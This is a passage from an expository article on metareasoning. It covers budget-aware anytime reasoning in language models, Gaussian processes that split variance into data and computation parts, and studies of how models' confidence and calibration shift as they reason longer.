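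The other persistent problem is a regress. Working out the best sequence of computations is itself a computation, often a harder one than the original problem, and a reasoner could then ask whether that computation is worth doing. According to *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024), most recent studies use greedy or approximate solutions, or consider only small problems.

A rough estimate is often enough. Tolpin and Shimony (2010), in *Rational Value of Information Estimation for Measurement Selection*, studied a program that chooses which measurements to take before it acts. Cruder estimates of each measurement's value saved a lot of computation and reduced the reward only slightly.

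The bet shows where the regress can sensibly stop. At q = ½, knowing which kind of question it faces is worth 0.9 to the reasoner, so it shouldn't pay more than that even for a perfect test. If no test is cheap enough, it should compute first and open the box if that fails. But the reasoner still needs a value for q and the 60% chance of success, which usually come from experience with similar questions, so it eventually has to follow some rule without first calculating whether to follow it.

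### Versions for language models

A language model's reasoning text can serve as an anytime algorithm. One can cut the text off at any point and ask the model to answer from what it has written so far. Zhang, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data*, did this with seven models, including Grok-3, GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B. They cut reasoning about trip planning at 100 to 800 tokens, and reasoning about contest mathematics (AIME) and graduate-level science at 200 to 1,600. Their *Anytime Index* sums up each resulting profile in one number:

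Index = Σₜ ½(Q*ₜ + Q*ₜ₊₁)(bₜ₊₁ − bₜ) / [(b_T − b₁) · Q_max].

Here bₜ is the t-th token budget, b_T is the largest budget, Q*ₜ is the best score at any budget up to bₜ, and Q_max is the best score any method reached. The index is the area under the curve of Q*ₜ against budget, as a share of the largest possible area, so a model scores higher if it reaches good answers at smaller budgets.

The best score so far can't go down, so it hides cases where more thinking hurts. On AIME, GPT-oss-120B averaged 43.9% across the budgets but got only 32.0% at the largest one. Its index was 54.4 out of 100. A user could have benefited from the better scores at smaller budgets only by knowing when to stop, and the index is calculated as if somebody knew.

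Zhang and colleagues also showed each model pairs of its own reasoning samples, cut to the same length, where one led to a better answer than the other. This raised GPT-oss-120B's average index over the three benchmarks from 54.7 to 65.8 without further training.

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization*, trained a small model to do well at whatever token budget it was given. Training maximized its expected score at a budget drawn at random from 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens. If each budget is equally likely, reasoning that supports the right answer from 4,000 tokens onward has an expected score of ¾, while reasoning that supports it only at 8,000 has an expected score of ¼. They trained on 40,315 mathematics problems and tested on five benchmarks.

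| Training | Average accuracy over 32 budgets | Accuracy at 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 39.8% | 45.6% |
| Standard method, rewarding only the final answer | 43.0% | 50.7% |
| Qi and colleagues' method, full budget only | 44.9% | 52.7% |
| Qi and colleagues' method, random budgets | 46.0% | 52.5% |

Most of the improvement over the standard method came from other changes, such as training the model separately to answer from unfinished reasoning. Random budgets added 1.1 points on average across budgets and made almost no difference at the largest budget. The training improved performance across budgets, but someone else still had to choose the budget for the model.

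Another method is Rational Metareasoning, which De Sabbata and colleagues introduced in 2024 and Oh and Gobet (2025) describe in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*. The reward for a piece of reasoning is how much it increases the logarithm of the correct answer's probability, minus a penalty for each token. If reasoning raises that probability from 50% to 80%, the gain is ln(0.8/0.5), or 0.47, so with a penalty of 0.001 per token, the reward is positive for up to 470 tokens.

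Models trained this way wrote less for easy problems and more for hard ones. Reasoning about a coin toss would not help on average, so the penalty for using tokens would discourage it. But calculating the reward requires the correct answer, so on a new question a model has to rely on what it learned in training, unless it can predict how much it would gain from using more tokens.

Models without such training seem to allocate their tokens poorly. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) reports that reasoning models fail to ration computation across questions. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) reviews research in which models with one token budget for several questions respond only weakly to how many points each question is worth. The value of computation implies that a bet that pays 100 should get more hours than one that pays 10.

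Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Thinking*, built an agent at Meta that decides explicitly what to compute next. "Workers", which are model calls or coding agents, do the task. A controller assesses their output, proposes next steps, weighs those steps against the remaining budget, and then assigns the work or stops. The model does this weighing in words, without a formula. The researchers compared this agent with a simpler controller that had the same models, workers and budget but chose each action in a single call based on the full history.

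At the largest budgets, the new agent scored higher than the simpler controller on all four benchmarks with each of three models. In one benchmark, ProgramBench, an agent must rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy it can run but not read. With GPT-5.5 and 1,200 model calls, the new agent passed 71.5% of the hidden tests on average, compared with 63.7% for the simpler controller and 58.0% for OpenAI's Codex.

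| Model and controller | 400 calls | 1,200 calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, simpler controller | About 64% | 63.7% |
| GPT-5.5, explicit meta-reasoning | 64.1% | 71.5% |
| Opus 4.8, simpler controller | 62.7% | 65.3% |
| Opus 4.8, explicit meta-reasoning | 56.6% | 67.2% |

GPT-5.5's profile is flat under the simpler controller, but the same model gained seven points under a different one, so the flat profile doesn't show that the model had nothing left to compute. The simpler controller stopped after using only about 18% of its 1,200 calls. Stopping early doesn't explain everything, though, because with Opus 4.8 the same controller roughly doubled its calls between the two budgets and gained just 2.6 points. The two controllers differ in their stages, notes and memory, and the experiments don't show which of these differences mattered.

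Meta-reasoning can itself hurt performance. With Opus 4.8 and a budget of only 400 calls, the extra deliberation left the agent six points behind. The call budget also doesn't distinguish computing from looking. A worker that runs the original program on a new input is gathering evidence, but it draws on the same calls as a worker that is thinking. An agent designed to choose between computing and looking would need to value them separately.

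The controller was sometimes much better than the workers at recognising correct work. On olympiad proofs with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the workers' own confidence had an AUROC of 0.55, close to guessing, while the controller's verdicts had one of 0.88. But on a set of chess problems, the agent did worse than the simpler one. In a sample of those runs, Dahal and colleagues found that extra checking had unsettled answers that were already right. Skyrms's condition fails in such cases, and further thinking would have been a mistake even if it had taken no time or compute.

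## A statistical model in which the two uncertainties add up exactly

A reasoner with only one overall figure for its uncertainty can't tell from it whether to do more computation or gather more data. For Gaussian processes, a family of statistical models, researchers have found a way to make that figure exactly the sum of a part due to limited data and a part due to unfinished computation.

### Predictions with error bars

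A Gaussian process predicts an unknown quantity, with an error bar, from measurements of related quantities. Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate the temperature in a village without a thermometer from weather station readings. The model assumes that the temperatures at any set of places follow a joint normal distribution (a bell curve in several dimensions). A formula called the kernel gives the covariance between the temperatures at any two places, which is usually higher when the places are close together.

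Let k₀ be the variance of the village's temperature before any readings, and k the list of its covariances with the n stations. Let K be the n × n table of covariances among the stations, with the variance of the measurement noise added along the diagonal, and let y be the readings, expressed as differences from the expected temperature. Then

prediction = kᵀK⁻¹y, and variance = k₀ − kᵀK⁻¹k.

The inverse, K⁻¹, corrects for overlapping information. Two stations side by side provide nearly the same information, so together they should count for less than two on opposite sides of the village. The variance depends on where the stations are but not on their measurements.

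Computing the inverse is also the slowest step. The standard method takes time proportional to n³, so doubling the number of stations makes it take eight times as long. For 1.8 million data points, the table would fill about 27 terabytes. People with large data sets therefore use approximations, and usually treat the resulting error bar as if it came from the exact calculation.

### Splitting the variance

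Wenger, Pleiss and colleagues (2022), in *Posterior and Computational Uncertainty in Gaussian Processes*, argue that this is a mistake, because "finite compute is as true a source of posterior uncertainty as finite data". The prediction depends on n weights, K⁻¹y, which the forecaster hasn't fully worked out. Their algorithm starts with a normal distribution over what the weights might be, and repeats three steps:

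1. Choose a direction, which is a list of n numbers that sets how much attention each data point gets.
2. Multiply K by a vector to find how far the current weights are from reproducing the readings in that direction.
3. Update the distribution over the weights by Bayes' rule, as if the result were a measurement.

Pettigrew's theory treats calculations the same way. After i steps the algorithm has a partial inverse,

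Cᵢ = S(SᵀKS)⁻¹Sᵀ,

where the columns of S are the directions chosen so far. Only a small i × i table needs inverting. With Cᵢ in place of K⁻¹, the variance becomes

k₀ − kᵀCᵢk = (k₀ − kᵀK⁻¹k) + kᵀ(K⁻¹ − Cᵢ)k.

The first part is the variance that would remain after the full calculation. It is empirical uncertainty, though Wenger and colleagues call it "mathematical". The second part comes from unfinished computation. The split is meaningful, even though the equation only subtracts a term and adds it back, because K⁻¹ − Cᵢ is exactly the algorithm's remaining uncertainty about the weights. The second part is therefore never negative and reaches zero when the computation is complete.

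### Two weather stations

Suppose the village's temperature has a variance of 1 before any readings. The temperatures at stations A and B each have a correlation of 0.6 with the village's and none with each other, and the stations' thermometers have no error. K then has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, and each station removes 0.6² = 0.36 from the variance.

| Readings processed | Total variance | Due to finite data | Due to unfinished computing |
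|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| A only | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Both | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0 |

Only the variances add up, because the error bar is the square root of the variance. After one station the total error bar is 0.8, while separate error bars for the two uncertainties would be 0.53 and 0.6, which sum to 1.13.

The 0.36 also measures how far the prediction is likely to move. When the forecaster processes B's reading, which is already on file, the prediction will change by 0.6 times that reading. Under the model, the reading has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the change has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.36. The no-expected-drift principle requires the mean to be 0 but does not determine the variance.

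### What Wenger and colleagues prove

The split is one of three main results. Another is that the unfinished prediction converges to the exact one. If μ* is the exact prediction as a function of place, μᵢ the prediction after i steps and μ₀ the starting one, then

‖μ* − μᵢ‖ ≤ ρ(i) · √(1 + σ²/λ) · ‖μ* − μ₀‖.

Here σ² is the noise variance, λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the table without noise, and the double bars denote the kernel's norm, a measure of a function's size that is larger for rougher functions. The factor ρ(i) depends on the chosen directions and reaches zero after at most n steps if none of them is redundant.

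Badly chosen directions can delay all progress until the last step. Suppose both stations read 1, and the first step only compares them. Their difference is 0, so the prediction stays at 0, although the finished prediction is 1.2. This is the flat performance profile of a slow computation, but the variance also stays at 1, so the forecaster doesn't become falsely confident.

The remaining result is a worst-case guarantee. For functions of size 1 or less, the largest possible error at a place is the square root of the total variance (plus σ², if there is noise). The largest possible gap between the unfinished and the finished prediction is the square root of the computing part. With station A processed, these limits are 0.8 and 0.6, and they triple for functions of size up to 3. The guarantee has limited use because the size of the real function is usually unknown. With the usual kernels,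 even a function drawn at random from the Gaussian process almost surely has no finite size.

### What goes wrong when the computing part is ignored

A popular approximation called SVGP summarises the data through a limited set of "inducing points", which act like invented measurements. It can understate the uncertainty near an inducing point with no real data nearby. Wenger and colleagues compared SVGP with a version of their own method that used the same inducing points, on data sets with 5,287 to 57,247 training points, and averaged the results over ten random splits of each. Their method had lower prediction errors on every data set, even though they had tuned the kernel settings for SVGP. But it also used more computation, which grows with n² per step, compared with n for SVGP, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better for a fixed amount of computation.

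The comparison with conjugate gradients, a standard way to solve large systems of equations, is easier to interpret because both methods made identical predictions and had about equally good error bars. The new method halved the computation by reusing its earlier calculations to get the error bars, while the existing software needed a second round of calculation.

Wenger, Wu and colleagues (2024) report in *Computation-Aware Gaussian Processes* that SVGP also tends to overestimate measurement noise. It smooths over patterns in the data and counts them as noise. This error is particularly bad for a reasoner deciding what to do next, because it makes compute-limited ignorance look like aleatoric uncertainty, so the reasoner sees no reason to keep computing.

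### Larger data sets and other models

The 2022 algorithm needs about n² operations per step, which is still too many for millions of points, and it doesn't choose the kernel's settings. The 2024 version deals with both problems. It divides the data into 512 blocks, represents each block by a weighted sum, and learns the weights together with the kernel settings. On the largest data set, each sum combines about 3,600 measurements. Judging the settings only by how well they fitted the 512 sums gave poor predictions, so the training objective also covers the individual data points.

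The table gives results on four of their six data sets. The score is the average negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the values that occurred. SGPR is an older inducing-point method that doesn't scale to the two largest sets.

| Data set | Training points | Exact | Computation-aware | SGPR | SVGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinsons | 5,288 | −3.645 | −3.449 | −3.245 | −2.858 |
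| Bike | 15,642 | −3.472 | −2.438 | −3.017 | −2.256 |
| Road | 391,387 | – | −0.291 | – | 0.149 |
| Power | 1,844,352 | – | −2.103 | – | −2.104 |

On Road, the new method's typical prediction error was also much smaller than SVGP's, at 0.159 against 0.277, for about the same running time. On Power, the two methods tied on this score, though the new method's 95% intervals came closer to containing 95% of the test values. The Power run took about four and a half hours on a single graphics processor. On Bike, SGPR was clearly better, so keeping track of unfinished computation doesn't guarantee that a method makes the best use of the computation it does.

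*Computation-Aware Kalman Filtering and Smoothing* (Pförtner, Wenger and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to quantities that change over time and applies it to about 4 million observations of the Earth's surface temperature. To save memory, the algorithm discards some intermediate results. It adds the resulting uncertainty to the computing part of the variance, so limited memory widens the error bar in the same way as limited time.

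The variance no longer covers all of the error when the data aren't normally distributed, as when a model sorts items into categories. For such cases, Tatzel, Wenger and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating Non-Conjugate Gaussian Processes By Trading Off Computation For Uncertainty*, approximate the true distribution with a normal one and then solve a series of ordinary Gaussian process problems. The variance covers the unfinished work on each problem but not the error from the normal approximation, which Tatzel and colleagues expect to be small for large data sets. Their method beat SVGP on accuracy, log-likelihood and calibration error on 100,000 artificial data points in ten categories, but its calibration error was slightly worse on images of handwritten digits.

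### When the computing part is too large

The two uncertainties can add up exactly to the total even if the computational uncertainty poorly describes what remains to be computed. Hegde, Adil and Cockayne (2024) show in *Calibrated Computation-Aware Gaussian Processes* that this happens when the directions come from conjugate gradients, the most common choice.

The two-station example shows why. Conjugate gradients uses the current mismatch with the data as its direction, so its first direction is the vector of readings. If A reads 1 and B reads −1, a single step gives the finished prediction, 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. But the two stations' contributions at the village cancel in this direction, so the formula leaves the variance at 1 and attributes 0.72 of it to unfinished computing, although no computing remains. The update assumes that the direction was chosen without looking at the readings, so it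 doesn't account for what that choice reveals about them.

Hegde and colleagues prove that if the function comes from the assumed Gaussian process, a calibrated method for solving the equations gives calibrated error bars. They recommend Gauss–Seidel iteration, which corrects the weights one at a time in a fixed order. In 1,000 simulations with 400 data points and five steps each, a statistical test found clear miscalibration for conjugate gradients (p = 0.0084) but none for Gauss–Seidel (p = 0.67). Gauss–Seidel also predicted better at first, though conjugate gradients overtook it after more steps. Gauss–Seidel has to start again for each new set of places to predict, so it suits problems that need few predictions.

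### Why the total doesn't reveal its parts

Suppose a second forecaster has station A but never received a reading from B.

| Forecaster | Total variance | Due to finite data | Due to unfinished computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has B's reading but hasn't processed it | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Has no reading from B | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0 |

The two forecasters have identical error bars, even though one should compute more and the other should get more data. This is true in general because the algorithm gives the same answer whether it has ignored a data point or never had it. The total uncertainty can therefore be calculated without the unprocessed data, which takes little compute. To separate the total into its two parts, the forecaster needs K⁻¹, which would take too much compute to calculate.

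A forecaster can still learn something about the split. It can check whether any readings remain unprocessed. If the kernel settings stay fixed, any fall in the variance from further computation on the same data comes from the computing part, which must have been at least that large.

The forecaster can also compare possible next steps without knowing the split, because the variance doesn't depend on the readings. Processing B would reduce the variance by 0.36. A new station with a correlation of 0.5 with the village and none with A or B would reduce it by 0.25. These figures and the price of each step may be enough to choose between processing B and adding the station. In 2024, Wenger and colleagues similarly described choosing a direction as a form of active learning, in which a learner picks its own observations.

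All of this depends on the model being right. If the true correlation between A and the village is 0.1 because of a mountain range, the figure of 0.28 is wrong, and neither part of the variance includes that error.

It also relies on knowing exactly what computation remains. The forecaster has a complete table of covariances and is certain to finish in n steps. A mathematician looking for a proof has no such table, no number of steps after which the search must be over, and no formula for how strongly the next idea will bear on the answer. The mathematician therefore has to judge from experience how much their mind might change with further work.

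## Experiments that vary how long a language model thinks

Like the mathematician, a language model has no formula for how much its next thousand tokens will change its answer. But researchers can vary how long it thinks, ask it the same questions at each setting, and compare its confidence with its accuracy. To interpret the results, we first need to know how a sound reasoner's confidence would change with more thinking.

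### How a sound reasoner's confidence changes

Take 100 yes-or-no questions like the mathematical one in the bet, where the reasoner starts at 50% and an hour of computing has a 60% chance of finding the answer. After an hour it will have settled about 60 questions, half as "yes" and half as "no", and will still be at 50% on the other 40. Its average confidence in whichever answer it favours is then

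0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 50% = 80%.

Its accuracy also rises to 80%, because it is right on the 60 settled questions and guesses 20 of the other 40 correctly. Its probability for "yes" still averages 50%, as the no-expected-drift principle requires. If the 100 questions were instead about coins in sealed boxes, an hour of thought would change none of these figures.

| Questions | Confidence in the favoured answer | Accuracy | Average probability of "yes" |
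|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical, before thinking | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Mathematical, after an hour | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Sealed coins, before thinking | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Sealed coins, after an hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Rising confidence is a fault only when accuracy doesn't rise with it. A model whose confidence about the coins rose from 50% to 80% while its accuracy stayed at 50% would have a calibration error of 0.30.

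Mixing the two kinds of question can hide this fault. Suppose half the questions are mathematical and half are about coins. A sound reasoner is 65% confident on average and gets 65% right. A model that assigns 65% confidence to every answer, including those about coins, could also get 65% right and have a calibration error of zero. The fault would show only in its AUROC, which would be 0.5 because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

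Before it starts thinking, the reasoner also has two confidences to report. It gives "yes" a 50% chance, but it should give itself an 80% chance of answering correctly after an hour of thought. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction for language models in *CALIBER*. Confidence before thinking should be the model's usual success rate on the question, while confidence afterwards should be the chance that its answer is right, given the reasoning that led to it. They trained models to state both. The target for the first was the share of correct answers among several attempts, and for the second it was 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. On a set of mathematics problems, this roughly halved a 7-billion-parameter model's calibration error compared with the best method that trained only one confidence.

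On a single question, thinking can also rightly reduce confidence, as when a chess player finds a good defence to a planned sacrifice. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes an agent choosing among four actions. Reasoning made the agent much less sure of a location (the entropy of its decoded belief rose from 0.26 to 1.57), yet it chose a better action. Its expected regret, or shortfall from the best available choice, fell from 2.39 to 0.21.

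### Questions that thinking can settle

Contest mathematics is the easiest place to look for the right pattern, because enough reasoning can solve every problem. In *Is That Your Final Answer?*, Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (2025) gave 30 problems from the 2024 AIME to two open models, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B, with reasoning limits from 500 to 8,000 tokens. If a model tried to finish early, they added the word "Wait" to its reasoning to keep it going, and at the limit they forced it to answer. They measured a model's confidence by the probability it gave to the tokens of its answer, and accepted the answer only if that confidence exceeded a threshold of 0, 0.5 or 0.95.

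With no threshold, the models answered every problem, and their accuracy rose with the budget. With a high threshold, they answered few problems at small budgets and more at large ones. Accuracy on the answered problems sometimes fell as the budget grew, apparently because the models were answering problems they had skipped at smaller budgets. R1-32B's average confidence in its correct answers also rose with the budget, even as it found more of them.

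A threshold is useful when wrong answers are penalized. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, answering is worthwhile above 50% confidence. If a wrong one loses 20, the confidence needed rises to 20/21, or about 95%. Jurayj and colleagues found that the 0.95 threshold greatly improved both models' scores with the 1-point penalty. The two models did about equally well when they had to answer everything, but with the threshold R1-32B did much better at large budgets, evidently because its confidence was a better guide to which answers to keep.

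This is encouraging, but the experiment used only 30 problems, and a model could in principle solve all of them by thinking. The experiment shows that a model can withhold an answer it hasn't finished working out, but abstention tests with missing information measure a different skill.

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a wider range of questions and asked models to state their confidence in words. It tested o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at low, medium and high reasoning effort on five benchmarks. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, average accuracy was 10.8 points higher at high effort than at low effort, and calibration error was 5.5 points lower. If the models were overconfident at both levels, their stated confidence must have risen by only about 5 points, so more thinking narrowed the existing gap between confidence and accuracy but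 did not close it.

On average across all five benchmarks, deeper reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration, although the paper's abstract reports that reasoning models "become even more overconfident with deeper reasoning".

### Questions where thinking has little to work on

The abstract's warning applies better to SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions that a model without a search tool can answer only if it learned the fact in training. Going from low to high effort raised accuracy slightly but raised calibration error much more. On such questions, both models should have behaved more like the reasoner with the sealed coins than they did.

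Mei and colleagues also looked separately at questions that the models got wrong at every level of effort. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so the calibration error equals the average confidence. It rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude, which means both models became more confident in their wrong answers.

A perfectly calibrated reasoner could show the same pattern. Suppose thinking raises a reasoner's confidence from 50% to 90% on each of 100 questions, and it gets 90 of them right. Its confidence has also risen by 40 points on the 10 it gets wrong. Looking only at the wrong answers selects the cases where good reasoning happened to mislead. The SimpleQA result is stronger evidence of a fault because it includes both right and wrong answers.

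Calibration also depends on what the extra tokens are used for. In another experiment, Mei and colleagues gave a model's reasoning to a fresh copy of the model and asked for a new confidence estimate for the original answer. When they told the copy to look for flaws, calibration improved for DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, especially on SimpleQA. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's calibration got worse, and the share of its answers with a stated confidence between 90% and 95% nearly doubled.

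The most detailed experiment on thinking budgets tests how well models judge scientists' confidence. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) labels many statements in its reports with low, medium, high or very high confidence. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, removed the labels from 300 statements and asked models to guess them. They ran Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking budgets from 0 to 24,576 tokens.

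| Thinking budget | Accuracy on climate statements |
|---|---|
| 0 | 41.7% |
| 64–192 tokens (best) | 45.0% |
| 768 tokens (worst) | 35.7% |
| 24,576 tokens | 41.7% |

With the labels scored from 0 to 3, the model's guesses were 6% too high on average with no reasoning and 21.3% too high with 384 tokens of reasoning. In the same test on 1,053 substances and exposures that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified by strength of evidence, the excess grew from 15.6% to 35.6% at 320 tokens, while accuracy dropped from 66.9% to 62.4% as soon as the model began to reason.

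"Overconfident" here means that the model overestimated how sure the experts were. Nobody asked how sure it was of its own guesses, and a model could guess "high" too often while admitting that it was only guessing. With 300 statements, the margin of error on each accuracy figure is nearly 6 points, so the early gain of 3.3 points could be chance. Still, the guesses became more extreme without becoming more accurate, as one would expect if reasoning about a statement makes it seem better established.

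When Lacombe and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro search the web, its accuracy rose from 48.7% to 89.3%. They conclude that models lack access to evidence more than they lack reasoning. But the test statements come from published reports that print the label in brackets after each sentence. The search may have found those reports, so the model may have copied the labels instead of weighing evidence.

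Either way, the task resembles the question about Messi's club, because a committee chose each label and a model can't deduce that choice from the sentence alone. Examples of how the IPCC uses its labels helped more than reasoning did. A much older kind of model with only 355 million parameters, trained on 7,794 labelled statements, got 53.7% right, more than any of the reasoning models did without search.

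### Models trained to reason, compared with others

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, report results that favour reasoning. In a preregistered study, they compared five reasoning models, including o3 and DeepSeek-R1, with six others, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Their test, LifeEval, gives the model a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death, then states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables give the true probability.

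| | Reasoning models | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance that the guess was close enough | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Average stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Calibration error (ECE) | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation of stated confidence with the true chance | 0.94 | 0.48 |

Nobody can work out when a particular person will die, and even the best possible guesses would have been right only 56.8% of the time. Both groups of models came close to that limit, so the reasoning models were hardly better at guessing, but they were much better at stating the odds. This case is important for telling the two kinds of ignorance apart because the answer depends on missing evidence, while one can calculate the odds. Thinking can improve a model's estimate of the odds without making the answer any more certain, and these models seem to have used it that way.

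The study compares different models, though, rather than one model thinking for different lengths of time. Some of the non-reasoning models were older or much smaller, and the life tables may have been in the training data. The fairest comparison is probably between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, which share a base model and had calibration errors of 0.031 and 0.124, respectively. Michael and colleagues also prompted all the models to reason step by step on this test, so the difference probably has more to do with how well the models were trained to reason than with whether they reasoned at all.

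Even so, the models' confidence changed too little with difficulty. When a guess had to be within one year of the correct answer, average confidence across all eleven models was 34.2%, but only 9.6% of guesses succeeded. When it had to be within 20 years, average confidence was 80.5% and 92.0% succeeded. This "hard-easy effect", which is well known in people, was over four times as strong in the non-reasoning models as in the reasoning ones.

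*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) does vary the budget, but it is a much smaller study and deserves little weight. Hiremath and Hiremath tested Llama-3.1-8B on 47 trick questions, controlled the budget only by asking for shorter or longer reasoning, and could score just 42% of all the responses they collected. They also tested a larger Llama model, but didn't compare budgets for it. They argue that reasoning can induce overconfidence, but the gap between the small model's average confidence and its accuracy shrank from 49 points with no reasoning to 25 with the most. They also report expected calibration errors of 0.044 and 0.015 for those two settings, which can't be right if they describe the same responses, because expected calibration error can never be smaller than the overall gap between confidence and accuracy.

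### How reasoning text commits a model to its answer

One proposed explanation for overconfidence is that a model's reasoning commits it to an answer before it states it. Suppose a model makes a division error and writes "so 7 divides the number, and it is composite". If someone then asks whether the number is prime, the model will give "no" a probability close to 1. That probability mostly measures whether "no" is consistent with the preceding text, and it would be just as high if the division had been correct.

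Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, tested this idea on vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They compared three measures of confidence: the probability of the answer's tokens, the model's yes-or-no verdict on whether its answer was correct, and the agreement among ten separately generated answers. They scored each measure by how well it ranked right answers above wrong ones, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. The table shows these scores for three versions of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on MathVista, a set of math questions with pictures.

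| | No reasoning | Prompted to reason | Trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63.6% | 70.4% | 80.3% |
| Ranking by token probability | 0.432 | 0.219 | 0.011 |
| Ranking by the model's own verdict | 0.473 | 0.557 | 0.291 |
| Ranking by agreement | 0.345 | 0.684 | 0.767 |

As accuracy rose, token probability became almost useless for spotting errors. It tended to increase when the model reasoned and kept increasing as the reasoning went on, at nearly the same rate for right and wrong answers.

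The length of the reasoning doesn't explain this, because longer reasoning went with lower confidence, which makes sense if models write more about harder questions. To test commitment directly, Welch and colleagues took 3,900 cases in which the reasoning mentioned the final answer, blanked out every mention, and recalculated that answer's probability.

| Text the model saw before its answer | Ranking by token probability |
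|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.498 |
| Full reasoning | 0.141 |
| Reasoning with random words blanked out | 0.210 |
| Reasoning with the answer blanked out | 0.475 |

Blanking out the answer restored nearly all of the lost ranking quality, while blanking out the same number of random tokens restored little. This is good evidence that the model's own mentions of an answer inflate the probability it assigns to that answer. The result is less clear for MathVista, where even random blanks badly damaged the ranking, perhaps because they broke up the calculations.

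Agreement holds up better because each answer comes from a separate piece of reasoning. The attempts should converge when the information settles the question and the model can work it out, and scatter when each attempt commits to a guess. But a model will also agree with itself perfectly if it makes the same mistake every time, or if it always says "heads" when asked about a coin. On one of the four image sets, which asks for the breeds of cats and dogs, agreement's ranking score fell from 0.525 to 0.264 with reasoning. Recognising a breed takes little reasoning, so the extra text was of little use.

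Commitment explains inflated token probabilities well, but it may not explain why o3-mini stated higher confidence in words. Welch and colleagues found no systematic rise in the models' verdicts on their own answers. The inflation does matter for the AIME experiment, which relied on token probabilities. Those probabilities still helped R1-32B choose which answers to keep, but agreement among several attempts might have worked better.

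### The Martingale Score

The experiments so far need an answer key. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, propose a test that doesn't. To check the no-expected-drift principle, they fit a straight line to many pairs of earlier and later beliefs:

later belief − earlier belief = M × (earlier belief) + constant + error.

The slope M is the Martingale Score, which should average zero for a sound reasoner. A positive score means that beliefs that start high tend to rise relative to those that start low, a pattern He and colleagues call *belief entrenchment*. A negative score means that high beliefs tend to fall and low ones tend to rise.

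For example, suppose M is 0.1 and a model gives one claim a 90% chance and another a 10% chance. The change in the first belief should be about 8 percentage points more favourable than the change in the second.

They tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on three kinds of question:

- forecasts of real events, from the sites Metaculus and Polymarket
- contested opinions, from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView
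- whether a machine-learning conference accepted a paper, given its abstract and reviews

Each model reasoned step by step under three conditions: with no special instructions, with instructions to think critically, and with instructions to argue only for its existing view. This gave 54 combinations, and the score was positive in 51 of them. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper reviews and 0.103 for contested opinions. Telling the models to think critically barely helped, since the score averaged 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 with no special instructions.

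The three negative scores are odd. They all occurred in paper reviews when the model was told to argue only for its existing view, and one would expect that instruction to produce the most entrenchment.

He et al. also had two copies of a model debate each question. In forecasting, 12 of the 18 debate scores were negative, though none of the 18 differed significantly from zero. Debate seems to reduce entrenchment on factual questions, but many debate scores for paper reviews were still clearly positive.

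### What a positive score means

A positive Martingale Score shows that a model's beliefs before and after thinking are inconsistent, but not which of them are wrong. Suppose a model initially gives 60% to claims that are true 80% of the time and 40% to claims that are true 20% of the time. If thinking moves these probabilities to 80% and 20%, the score is strongly positive, even though thinking has corrected probabilities that were too close to 50%.

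He and colleagues therefore compared the scores with forecasting accuracy. When models reasoned step by step about forecasts, settings with a score near zero had Brier scores slightly better than 0.25, which is what always answering 50% would get. Settings with a score around 0.04 had Brier scores worse than 0.25. This suggests that the later beliefs were too extreme, but it is a correlation across settings, and something else about a model or its instructions could cause both the higher scores and the worse forecasts. He and colleagues didn't establish the same link for paper reviews. The models' updates also moved slightly towards the truth on average, so reasoning may have done some good despite the entrenchment.

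The effects are small at each step. With the average forecasting score of 0.037, a 20-point difference between two beliefs would grow by less than one point in a step. After ten steps at the same rate, it would be about 29 points. He and colleagues point out that the bias may add up in this way over a full chain of reasoning.

GPT-4o judged the beliefs by reading each piece of reasoning and assigning a probability after every step, which may differ from the probability the reasoning model would have given if asked. Other judge models gave similar ratings (correlations of about 0.75 to 0.78), and two human judges agreed about as well or better, although they rated only 20 and 18 problems.

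The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and most had no special training in reasoning. DeepSeek R1, which had such training, was significantly less entrenched than the rest. This agrees with the LifeEval results, where training to reason was also associated with more appropriate confidence.

### Newer models with new data

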